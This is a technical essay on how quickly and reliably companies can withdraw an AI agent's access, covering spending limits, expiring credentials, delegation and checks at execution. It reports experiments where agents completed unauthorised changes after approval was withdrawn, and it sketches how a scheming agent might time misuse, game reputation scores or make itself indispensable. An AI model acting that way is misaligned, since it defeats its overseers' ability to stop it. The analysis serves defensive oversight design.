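Willingness enters the formula in the same way as reliability. A company that has perfect tools but hesitates in one case out of five gets the same D as one that always acts but whose tools fail equally often. Engineers can raise q but can't compensate for a low w, which depends mostly on what cancellation would cost the company.

Assessors should average e^(−rT) over the whole range of delays, including incidents that nobody would detect, because a single figure for T can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose the company notices misbehaviour and cuts off access within an hour nine times out of ten, and never notices in the tenth case. The delay in that case is endless, so e^(−rT) is zero and its average over the ten cases is about 0.90. With q = 0.99, the correct D is 0.11, whereas using the typical delay of an hour would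 give 0.010.

The formula also assumes the company makes only one attempt to revoke access. If a second attempt a day later has an independent 0.8 chance of working, D for the one-hour case falls from 0.20 to about 0.04. The second attempt helps only if the two would fail for different reasons, so repeating a command that the server ignores would not lower D.

### Limits that an agent can use up before anyone reacts

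Both models treat access as a steady flow, in which an hour is worth very little compared with the months that might follow. That suits a subscription to market data fairly well but is badly wrong for the purchasing agent's payment token, which has a total limit of $50,000. If the agent can spend it all in ten minutes, cancelling the token after an hour saves nothing. The formula gives a D of 0.010 and would count the token as about $520, when nearly all of the $50,000 should count.

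Agents can spend this fast without meaning any harm. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study of AI risks by Google's security business Mandiant, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives details of the case in the headline. A financial-services company had given an agent access to its billing databases to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and it kept trying to force a correction. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Churchill's account is secondhand and appeared in a company newsletter, but its conclusion seems right that the company lacked a ceiling that would stop the agent, and that a dashboard reporting the spending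 afterwards could not have replaced one.

When revocation takes longer, the charges from stolen access can grow large. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports Mandiant's findings on criminals who take over companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the use of the models. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before they revoked the access. At a steady $100,000 a day, $1 million would take ten days, though the two figures may come from different incidents. The criminals were people, but a misbehaving agent with a credential could run up the same charges.

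### Why rate limits and revocation belong together

A limit on the rate of spending makes the delay matter again. Let L be the total limit, ℓ the most the agent can spend per hour, and T the delay in hours. If revocation works, the company loses at most ℓT, or L if that is smaller. If it fails, the agent can eventually spend all of L. The expected exposure is:

exposure = wq × min(L, ℓT) + (1 − wq) × L

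Suppose the company limits the agent to $500 an hour, takes two hours to cut it off, and has a wq of 0.99. The exposure is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $50,000, or $1,490. Dividing by L gives a D of about 0.03. This calculation leaves out time discounting, which makes almost no difference over a few hours. The actual loss would be either $1,000 or $50,000, so a company that could not survive the larger loss should look at both figures as well as the average.

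Here is the exposure for a total limit of $50,000 and a wq of 0.99, rounded to the nearest $10:

| Hourly limit | 1-minute delay | 2-hour delay | 1-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent can spend everything at once | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | $580 | $10,400 | $50,000 |
| $500 | $510 | $1,490 | $12,380 |
| $50 | $500 | $600 | $1,690 |

The speed of revocation makes no difference unless there is an hourly limit. If access is never revoked, a limit of $500 an hour only postpones the full loss by 100 hours. Someone who assessed the two controls separately might decide that neither achieves much, or give a full discount for each. The exposure depends on the hourly limit multiplied by the delay, so halving either reduces it by the same amount. These reductions matter less once the loss from failed revocation, here $500, makes up most of the exposure.

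Hourly limits also slow down legitimate transactions. An agent with a $500 limit would need 40 hours to place a $20,000 order. One alternative is a waiting period for large transactions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes controlling agents through a blockchain, gives the example of a $50,000 trade. A blockchain records transactions in successive batches called blocks, and in this design the trade cannot go ahead until 64 blocks after the agent submits it. If the agent's owner revokes its trading rights at block 5, the revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it takes effect at block 25 and the trade fails. If the owner waits until block 50, the revocation becomes final at around block 70, too late to be sure of stopping the trade.

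The paper requires the wait to exceed the time a revocation takes to become final, with some margin. But the design leaves the owner only 44 blocks to notice the problem and decide what to do. T is 25 blocks in the successful case, measured from the start of the unwanted behaviour, and most of the remaining margin depends on the owner's attention.

Another approach limits the number of actions an agent can take before it has to renew its credential. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, observes that the number of unauthorised actions after a revocation equals the agent's speed multiplied by the time its old credential keeps working. If the credential works for another minute, a person who acts once a second can take 60 unauthorised actions, while an agent that acts 100 times a second can take 6,000. If every credential expires after 50 uses, the agent can take at most 50 more actions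 with it after the company revokes its rights, however fast it works. The agent must then request a new credential, which the authority refuses, whereas an ordinary rate limit slows the agent down but leaves its old credential working.

In Parakhin's simulation of a fast agent, credentials that expired after 60 time units allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions. Sending a cancellation immediately still allowed 500, because it took 5 time units to arrive, and the cap of 50 uses allowed 50. The simulated agent acted at a fixed rate, so these results confirm the arithmetic but are not measurements of a real system. The cap's advantage also depends on the agent's speed. In a simulated bank with ten slower agents, the cap allowed about 32 unauthorised actions, compared with 30 for expiring credentials and 15 for immediate cancellation.

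However, Parakhin's count starts when the authority revokes the credential, whereas T starts when the agent misbehaves. An agent that nobody suspects will renew its credential every 50 actions, so the cap shortens only the part of the delay after revocation. Parakhin also points out that an agent could choose the 50 most damaging actions available. The payment token therefore needs a cap on the size of each payment as well as on the number of payments. Allowing five payments between renewals would expose $500 if each were capped at $100, but could expose the entire $50,000 if their size were not capped.

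Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent for each minute it holds a sensitive right, and they acknowledge a similar gap. An agent can exceed their limit on accumulated access by as much as the greatest authority it holds during the revocation delay, and they leave measuring that delay to a prototype. Their guarantee also requires every way the agent can act to go through the system that issues its rights, because a rate limit on one token does not restrict a second token that reaches the same bank account.

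### Where the assumptions break

The formula treats each grant separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives a simple example of what this misses. An agent with permission to buy one item delegates the task to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one item. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. The paper describes preventing this by reserving part of the shared allowance before each purchase, so that once one agent has reserved the item, nothing is left for the other.

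The error grows with the number of agents. In the simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, purchases that each passed their own check came to 2.4 times the company's overall limit with fifty agents, 9.7 times with two hundred and 48 times with a thousand. The simulation also included a circuit breaker that stopped all fifty agents once the observed loss reached the limit. The loss ended at 1.03 times the limit with instant observation, but at 2.2 times with a lag of fifty time steps, barely better than having no circuit breaker. The burst of buying also lasted fifty steps, so most of it was over before the circuit breaker reacted.

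Dependence between grants can raise or lower D. If an agent can reach the same account by ten routes, and revoking each one succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the chance of closing all ten is only about 0.90. Ignoring the delay, D for the account is then almost 0.10, although each route on its own has a D of 0.01. If all ten depend on a single switch, D stays at 0.01. But if that switch also controls many other accounts, there is a 1% chance of losing control of all of them at once. Adding up the discounted holdings then gives the right average loss but doesn't show how large the worst loss could be.

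The assumption that value flows steadily can fail even where no money is involved. An agent that can read a customer database may get everything it needs in the first few minutes. Cancelling its access stops later reading but, as Parakhin notes, does not remove what the agent already knows. For access like this, the assessor should replace e^(−rT) with an estimate of how much value is left after the delay. The formula errs the other way for an advertising account that takes months to build an audience, giving too small a discount for quick revocation.

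The assumption that fails most seriously is that the agent cannot influence T, q or w. Economists who study insecure property have had to drop the equivalent assumption. Rodriguez Acosta (2018), in *Resource management under endogenous risk of expropriation*, analyses the owner of a non-renewable resource who can reduce the risk of losing it. An agent that can plan might similarly lengthen T by waiting until Friday evening to misuse its token, when nobody will look at the account for 60 hours. For q = 0.99, this raises D in the steady-flow formula only from 0.010 to 0.034, but with the $500 hourly limit, the exposure rises from $1,490 to $30,200. Measuring T as the average response time on working days would miss this, so the assessor should use the delay at the moment that would suit the agent best.

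Influence over w matters even more. Suppose the agent's work becomes so important to the company that managers who discover a problem would cut the agent off only half the time. With a one-hour delay and q at 0.99, D rises from 0.010 to 0.505, although the token, its limit and the tools for cancelling it are unchanged.

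## How long it takes to withdraw access

The revocation delay, T, has four parts. Someone has to notice the problem, decide to act and issue the revocation, which must then reach every system that accepts the credential:

T = noticing + deciding + issuing + spreading

Suppose the company's purchasing agent starts placing unwanted orders at 9:00. An accountant spots them at 10:30, a manager decides at 10:50 to cut the agent off, an administrator deletes its key at 10:55, and the last server stops accepting the key at 11:11. T is 131 minutes, including the 16 minutes the deletion takes to spread to every server. If software had detected the orders and deleted the key within a minute, T would have been 17 minutes. With a spending limit of $500 an hour, the loss would fall from about $1,090 to about $140.

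### Which part of the delay dominates

When nobody is watching a credential, noticing the problem and deciding to act take up nearly all of the delay. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) describes a search of 431,875 public items, such as code repositories and software packages, that found 64,024 distinct keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The researchers rechecked 10,616 complete key pairs on 10 August 2026, and 88% still worked. That rate may be too high for leaked keys in general if they rechecked pairs that had worked before. Still, more than 9,000 working keys were in public view.

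NHI Management Group, which sells courses on managing software credentials, reports that 91.6% of leaked secrets still work five days after someone notifies the owner, and that only 20% of organisations have a formal process for revoking such keys. Since the owner already knows about the leak, the delay comes from deciding to revoke the key and issuing the revocation. In five days, even an agent limited to $500 an hour could spend the whole $50,000.

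The time a revocation takes to spread across services matters most when the other parts of the delay are already short, or when the agent can do serious damage in seconds. It depends mainly on how the services check credentials.

### Credentials that work until someone revokes them

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting software act on a user's account without the user's password. In outline, it works like this:

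1. The user approves the agent's request, and an authorisation server issues a token.
2. The agent attaches the token to each request it sends to a service, such as a mailbox.
3. The service either queries the authorisation server about the token or checks the signature and expiry date on the token itself.
4. When the user withdraws the approval, the authorisation server marks the token as invalid.

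After an agent's token is revoked, a service that queries a server to check the token on every request will reject the agent's next request. This adds a query to each request and makes the service depend on a server that may be down. If a service checks only the token's signature, it will accept the token until it expires. Large systems often compromise by caching recent results on many servers, so a revocation takes effect at different times in different places.

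In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) ran ten trials over two days. In each trial, Leon created a key for Google's cloud services, deleted it, and sent three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Leon sent requests more slowly than an attacker would, so the true maximum could be longer.

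Success rates also varied by location. In five further trials, a median of 22% of requests from a machine in Southeast Asia succeeded over the whole period, compared with about 49% from the United States and Europe. A company that tested its own cancellation from only one office could easily get a misleading result.

Google's newer keys for its Gemini models stopped working about a minute after they were revoked, and its service account keys after about five seconds. An assessor therefore needs the delay for each type of credential, because a single figure for the provider could be wrong by a factor of more than 200. Google at first declined to fix the delay but reopened the bug report as top priority on 22 May 2026, so the longest delays reported here may be out of date.

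Even a few seconds can be too long. Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted AWS key kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials with it. The company would see a successful deletion while the intruder still had access. In the delay model, this is a failure of q, the reliability of revocation, even though the delay T is short, and the loss no longer depends on the four seconds.

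### What browsers do with revoked certificates

Web engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A website's certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Someone who steals the key can impersonate the site until browsers reject the certificate.

The authority can publish a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, or the browser can send a query about each certificate it encounters. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) describes the three possible replies as good, revoked and unknown. In practice, getting no reply matters more. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers then connect anyway, and concludes that revocation is rarely effective. A thief who can intercept a user's traffic may also be able to block the query, so the check can fail during an attack.

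Lists avoid that weakness but are large. *CRLite*, Mozilla's 2025 account of Firefox's revocation system, puts the total size of about 3,000 active lists at 300 MB. Google's Chrome receives a daily selection of about 35,000 of the 4 million revocations, or roughly 1%. Desktop Firefox now uses a compressed record of all revocations in the public certificate logs. The record updates every 12 hours and requires about 300 kB of downloads a day. It also avoids the queries, which delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds and revealed to outsiders which sites a user was visiting.

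Mozilla has shown that broad revocation can work, at least on desktop computers, with revocations taking about half a day to spread. But a site owner whose key is stolen cannot choose which browsers visitors use, so anyone who measured the delay in Firefox alone would greatly overestimate how well revocation protects the site.

### Credentials that expire unless someone renews them

The alternative is to give each credential an end date and renew it only while the holder should keep its access. Computer scientists call such a grant a lease. The issuer withdraws access by not renewing the credential. Each service checks the end date against its own clock, so no message has to reach it, and the withdrawal takes effect at every service within the credential's remaining lifetime.

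AWS's *Secure access keys* explains that long-term keys work until someone revokes them, while temporary credentials include a token that expires. For Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, short-term keys last at most 12 hours, according to Trend Micro's *Check for Long-Term API Keys*. A short-term key leaked to a public repository would be useless by the next day, even if nobody noticed the leak.

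Access can also depend on a heartbeat, a regular signal that keeps the agent's credential valid. For example, a supervising program might send a signal every 10 seconds, and services might reject the credential after 30 seconds without one. If the supervisor crashes or an operator turns it off, the agent loses access within 30 seconds. The signal has to come from something that checks the agent's conduct, because a heartbeat from the agent's own software would show only that the agent is still running.

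Expiry may not end an agent's access, because an agent that nobody suspects can renew a short-lived credential, while a thief with a copy usually can't. The same is true of credentials capped at 50 uses. Requiring a person to approve each renewal helps, since the agent then loses access if the person overlooks the request. But people who approve hundreds of renewals a week may stop reading them.

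Browser makers and certificate authorities have chosen to rely more on expiry. In April 2025 they adopted the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. Of the 30 issuers that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also supported it. The maximum falls to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). *47-Day TLS Certificates* (Hicks, 2026) confirms that the first stage took effect on schedule.

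The ballot argues against relying on revocation, partly because of scale and partly because of the people involved. The CA/Browser Forum's rules already require authorities to revoke certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances, but authorities don't consistently do so, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. A revocation also works only if several parties act on it, whereas the Forum calls expiry dates "incredibly reliable". A certificate's contents become less accurate over time, for example when a domain changes hands, and a shorter lifetime limits this without anyone having to report the change.

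The delay formula gives a rough idea of how much shorter certificate lifetimes help. If someone steals a certificate on its first day and the browser ignores revocation, the thief's share of the full value, D, is 0.98 for a 398-day lifetime and 0.38 for a 47-day lifetime, with r = 0.01 per day and a 0.99 chance that expiry works. That is a large improvement, but 47 days would be dangerously long for an agent with payment rights.

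### Choosing a lifetime

Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more renewals and less time to repair the system that issues the certificates. Akamai, which sells certificate management, estimates that moving from yearly renewal to 47-day certificates multiplies the work by nine, and warns that organisations that track renewals by hand will have outages.

For an agent, the costs can be worked out in advance. Suppose a company has 20,000 agent credentials, each of which the agent renews halfway through its lifetime. A credential therefore always has between half and all of its lifetime left. If the issuing server fails for 30 minutes, the results are as follows:

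| Credential lifetime | Longest access after renewals stop | Renewals per second | Time without access in a 30-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.5 | None |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 11 | None |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 67 | 20 to 25 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 667 | 29 to 29.5 minutes |

With a spending limit of $500 an hour, cutting the credential lifetime from an hour to a minute saves at most about $490 per incident. But with a one-minute lifetime, every half-hour failure of the issuing server stops all the company's agents for nearly the whole half hour. The one-hour lifetime looks better here, but only because of the spending limit.

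If a service accepts credentials when it can't reach the revocation server, an outage leaves the agent with access it should have lost, whereas an outage of the renewal server takes away access the agent should have kept. Expiry therefore tends to improve q as well as limiting T, but the company loses work when agents can't renew. A company that automatically extends every credential during an outage gives up much of the safety benefit.

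### Access that an agent has passed on

An agent may delegate part of its task, and some of its access, to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that delegated to it has changed its plan. MiniScope, one system in the survey, deals with this by cancelling every session token that depends on a user's approval when the user withdraws that approval.

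VERA records delegations as a network and lets a company revoke individual links. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of approval still leads to it. This is convenient if two departments use the same agent and only one wants to stop. But a security team that believes the agent is dangerous has to find and cut every chain to remove its access.

Agents can also extend access past a token's expiry time by issuing new tokens. Suppose an agent has a one-hour token and, just before it expires, issues a one-hour token to a second agent, which does the same for a third. If services check only the expiry time on each token, the third agent can keep working until almost two hours after the first agent's token expired. A rule that no token may outlast the one it came from prevents this.

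*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that create modified successors. If the company revokes the original agent's rights while a descendant is offline, the descendant may later reconnect and present a stored grant that looks valid. Restoring an old version of an agent can also bring back its old permissions. In the paper's design, a broker outside the agents' control checks an agent's whole line of descent against the list of revocations before every protected action. Revocation then takes effect at the agent's next protected action, however long the agent was offline.

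They proved this under stated assumptions, the main one being that every action that matters goes through such a broker. Their prototype made all 32 test decisions correctly in two set-ups. The broker refuses an action when it can't confirm the current state of the permissions, so the company again gets a shorter delay but loses work during network failures.

Chains that cross several companies' systems are harder to manage because no single broker covers them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* compares its own time-limited delegations with an earlier proposal for a session manager that would revoke access across different protocols. A time limit needs less coordination because each system only has to enforce an expiry date. Neither method undoes actions an agent has already started, such as an order it has submitted.

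### Letting software make the decision

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "algorithmic circuit breakers". If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, or a monitoring system flags its behaviour as suspicious, software immediately cancels the agent's tokens and those of every agent further down the chain. T then no longer includes the time a manager takes to decide. The manager's reluctance also has no effect, so willingness to revoke, w, is effectively 1 for every problem the software detects.

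Misbehaviour is probably rare, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and on any given day one agent in 10,000 misbehaves. Each day, the detector catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the well-behaved agents. Over 100 days, it would catch 9 or 10 cases of misbehaviour and raise about 100 false alarms. If each alarm also stopped several dependent agents, managers would be tempted to raise the threshold or turn the detector off, and T would return to its earlier value.

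The paper warns that when software reassigns tasks, a single failure could set off a cascade of reassignments, so it suggests waiting periods and slower changes to reputation scores. For revocation, a waiting period should delay the return of access. If it delayed a second revocation, a misbehaving agent could exploit the delay.

The paper also mentions that an agent can build up a good reputation score by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A trigger based on a falling score may then react slowly to the first serious misuse. Direct limits, such as a maximum number of orders per hour, are harder to game in this way.

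A temporary suspension seems a better automatic response than permanent cancellation. The software could stop the agent's payments at once and leave a person an hour to restore or cancel its access. A false alarm would then interrupt the agent's work for at most an hour, and the delay before cancellation in real cases would still be short. Where interrupting an agent is dangerous, such as when it runs hospital equipment, even an hour may be too long, and the trigger should perhaps remove only the permissions involved in the suspicious behaviour.

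### When the party that objects did not grant the access

Withdrawing access can be slow when the party that wants to end it can't cancel the credential, as a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. According to a legal alert by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction against the assistant's use in Amazon accounts in March 2026.

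On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the reasoning. The federal computer crime law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the customer's machine, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. A similar claim under Californian law failed for the same reason. Amazon may still set rules for its site through its terms of service.

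Later that month, Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September, Amazon had returned to court with an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The underlying case is therefore still open, ten months after Amazon filed it.

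A customer can end the same access in seconds by turning the assistant off. T and q therefore depend on who would have to revoke the access, and an assessor worried about harm to Amazon should not use the customer's figures. Even if Amazon were certain to get a court order that worked after four months, D would be about 0.70 with r at 0.01 per day. Amazon's chance of getting a lasting order is plainly below 1, so the discount should be smaller still.

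Platforms can also block an agent without going to court. Constantin reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, an AI system made by Meta, from its store. Blocking can be much faster than litigation, but the platform first has to recognise the agent, which is harder when it works through a browser on the customer's own computer.

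## Whether withdrawal stops work already under way

The revocation delay ends when services stop accepting the agent's credential, but by then the agent may have started work that no longer depends on the credential. Suppose that at 10:00 the purchasing agent asks a payment service to send $500 an hour for eight hours the next day, and at 10:55 the company cancels its token. If the payment service checked the token only when it accepted the request, all eight payments still go out. This attempt doesn't count as a full success in q, the reliability of revocation, because it left $4,000 of the agent's spending in place, though the company might reasonably conclude that it had succeeded because the token no longer works.

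### What a revoked credential leaves running

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that how much revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. The company needs separate controls on data the agent has already copied, and nobody can recall information the agent has sent to someone else. Once the agent has submitted a request, stopping it requires the cooperation of the service that carries it out. If a purchase request times out, revoking the grant prevents a second attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first went through.

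Zhang and Xu recommend stopping pending actions, but this is hard when another company's computers are handling them, and commercial products may not be able to do it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that stops an agent by blocking the credentials it needs. MuleSoft says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of new requests, but blocking credentials does not by itself cancel a payment that another service has already scheduled.

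Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine what a company can conclude from the signals it usually gets when it shuts an agent down:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still take effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request and may have tried to stop | Work in progress, tasks passed to other agents, messages already sent |
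| The agent's program has exited | One program has ended | Queued jobs, scheduled jobs and credentials held elsewhere |
| The server has revoked the token | The server no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it, cached approvals, requests that services have already accepted |

Work can continue even when all three signals are present. In Zhu and Wang's main example, two principals, A and B, have each authorised the same remote worker, a program that carries out tasks for others. A task for A puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. A then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the local program exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a real transaction.

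Deleting the worker would prevent this but would also end work that B has authorised. Leaving it alone might let A's old task continue under B's approval, which B never gave for that purpose. Zhu and Wang's solution is to record which approval each task relies on. A task that relied on A's approval can continue only if it is explicitly reauthorised, independently of A's approval and only for the remaining work. If the task needed both approvals, it has to end. This goes further than VERA's rule that a shared agent keeps its access while one chain of approval remains, because that rule doesn't account for tasks the agent has already sent out under the withdrawn approval.

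### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts on an attempted revocation:

- **Stopped.** Every service where the old approval could have an effect now blocks it, and the records account for everything those services accepted before the block.
- **Not stopped.** There is positive evidence of something still live, such as an open task or an undelivered message.
- **Cannot tell.** Some evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service does not respond.

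Waiting never justifies changing either of the other verdicts to "stopped". Checking each service for pending work isn't enough either, because two services can both correctly report none while a message is in transit between them. The records of what each one sent and received also have to match. If a service provides no way to list or block pending work, Zhu and Wang show that the only sound verdict is "cannot tell", however much the company knows about everything else.

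Tests of the method covered 17 small cases. In the central comparison, a program had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began. Cancellation alone let the action through in both cases. Withdrawing the approval in the central records, without a block at the service that performs the action, also let it through in the one case tested. Adding that block stopped the action in both cases tested. The tests ran locally with harmless stand-ins for real actions, so they show which step stops the action but don't measure how often real revocations fail.

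An assessor estimating q must decide how to count unclear cases. Suppose a company has revoked access 100 times and later finds that 90 attempts stopped everything, 4 did not, and 6 cannot be judged. Then q lies between 0.90 and 0.96. If the delay is negligible and the company always acts, D lies between 0.04 and 0.10. Counting every unclear case as a success would therefore give the agent less than half the weight it would get if they were all counted as failures.

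### When pausing the agent does not pause its actions

Before revoking access, a company may try to pause or cancel the agent through the framework that runs it, the software that passes the model's requests to its tools. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls do what their names imply. An operator would expect that no action needing approval happens during an approval pause, that a rejected action never happens, that resuming doesn't repeat finished work, and that nothing more happens after a cancellation or timeout.

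Khan wrote minimal test programs for six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. The programs used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. None of the six fully honoured pause, cancel and timeout.

Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch waiting for approval, while an action on a parallel branch went ahead. Rejecting the request afterwards could not undo that action. A faster reviewer would not have helped, because the action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could answer. CrewAI asks for a person's review only after a tool has run, so it has no such pause to test, but it failed on cancellation and timeouts.

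In every framework, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's doesn't allow its own timeout to be set on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids falsely implying that the timeout would stop the tool. Such differences suggest that the failures are avoidable.

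Khan then connected real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had tended to trigger the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a consequential action went through during an approval pause. The rate depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Runs in which an action went through |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

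The framework never stopped the action once a model had requested it in the same turn as other work. DeepSeek avoided the problem only because it made its requests one at a time. When Khan routed the same runs through a separate program that had to release each action, no action got through in any of the 1,200 runs.

Ordinary work triggers the problem less often. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. The models mostly gathered information in parallel, then issued writes (requests that change something) one at a time. The gap was therefore latent, although GPT-4o bundled several writes in 9 of the 52 batches with writes.

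That is only mildly reassuring, because a model's preference for working in sequence depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. The models tested are also well behind current ones, which may behave differently. An assessor can't count this preference as part of q, since an agent that wanted to get an action past a reviewer would have no reason to work in sequence.

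### Approvals withdrawn before the action

An agent can also act on an approval that no longer stands, because the owner may change their mind after the agent reads the approval but before it submits its request. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors had fixed all the problems. In 12 cases, the approval never covered what the product did. In the other five, something relevant changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script, and the product acted on the approval anyway.

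These real failures in deployed products are weak evidence about revocation. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and only one closely resembles a withdrawal of access. In that case, a queued action ran even though the policy governing it had since become stricter.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments test withdrawal more directly. Five models each worked through 18 office and software tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions for that approval still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change when the service did not enforce the rule itself.

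| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The numbers in the "no signal" column are high partly because of the design, since an agent that cannot learn of a withdrawal will carry on. But some changes were visible through the tools the agents already had, and the agents still completed most of those tasks without authority. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Most of Qwen's failures in the notice condition happened because it submitted the change before a notice could reach it.

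Notices are clearly worth sending if a company runs well-behaved agents. But they shouldn't raise q in a power score, because they work only if the agent complies.

In a further test, the models had to fix old bugs in a Python library using the coding agent OpenHands and then publish the result. In some runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. One version of the publishing service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state. With that version, GPT, Fable and Sonnet attempted 12 publications without permission, and all 12 went through, with code that passed its tests. Another version also checked the permission at the moment of publication and let none through. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging site for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed. Qwen and Gemma rarely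 got as far as publishing, even when the owner had not withdrawn permission.

The 12 out of 12 result is unsurprising, because a service that doesn't check permission will accept an unauthorised publication. The more useful finding is that nothing looked wrong afterwards. Similarly, on three τ-bench tasks, the benchmark's official scorer gave full credit for changes made after the customer's approval had lapsed. A company that judges revocation by whether its agents' work looks correct would miss these failures.

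### Access that outlasts its purpose

Sometimes nobody tries to revoke access when the need for it ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that need an extra file for one part of a task and keep access to it for the rest. Its proposed system, Portico, gives the agent a temporary handle for the file and cancels the handle when a trusted event, such as a passed test, shows that the need is over. The agent's own claim to have finished doesn't count, so the agent cannot use such a claim to extend its access.

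Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed all ten test runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the old access, Portico rejected all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. In six further cases with a live model, the attempted reuse involved changing files, altering version-control data or contacting outside servers. Portico blocked all six, and the version without revocation allowed them all.

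These results confirm that the mechanism works, and the ten-to-nothing split is what its design implies. They also isolate the effect of revocation, since the two versions behaved identically until the access ended. A third version still showed the agent a broad range of actions but checked each one when the agent tried to carry it out. It also blocked all six attempts, so the check seems to matter more than hiding the option.

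Withdrawing access early can keep agents from finishing their work. In 42 runs on real software projects, Portico completed 31 tasks, while the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some grants ended too soon, and some agents didn't ask for a new one. A company that loses a quarter of its agents' work this way may well make its grants last longer, which would increase the access its agents hold at any given time.

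### Checking at the point of effect

All four papers propose much the same remedy. The system that finally carries out an action, such as the payment service or the repository, should check at that moment that the agent still has authority, or should act only after a separate gate has checked. For the scheduled payments, the service would check the company's approval before each of the eight transfers, so the cancellation at 10:55 would stop them all.

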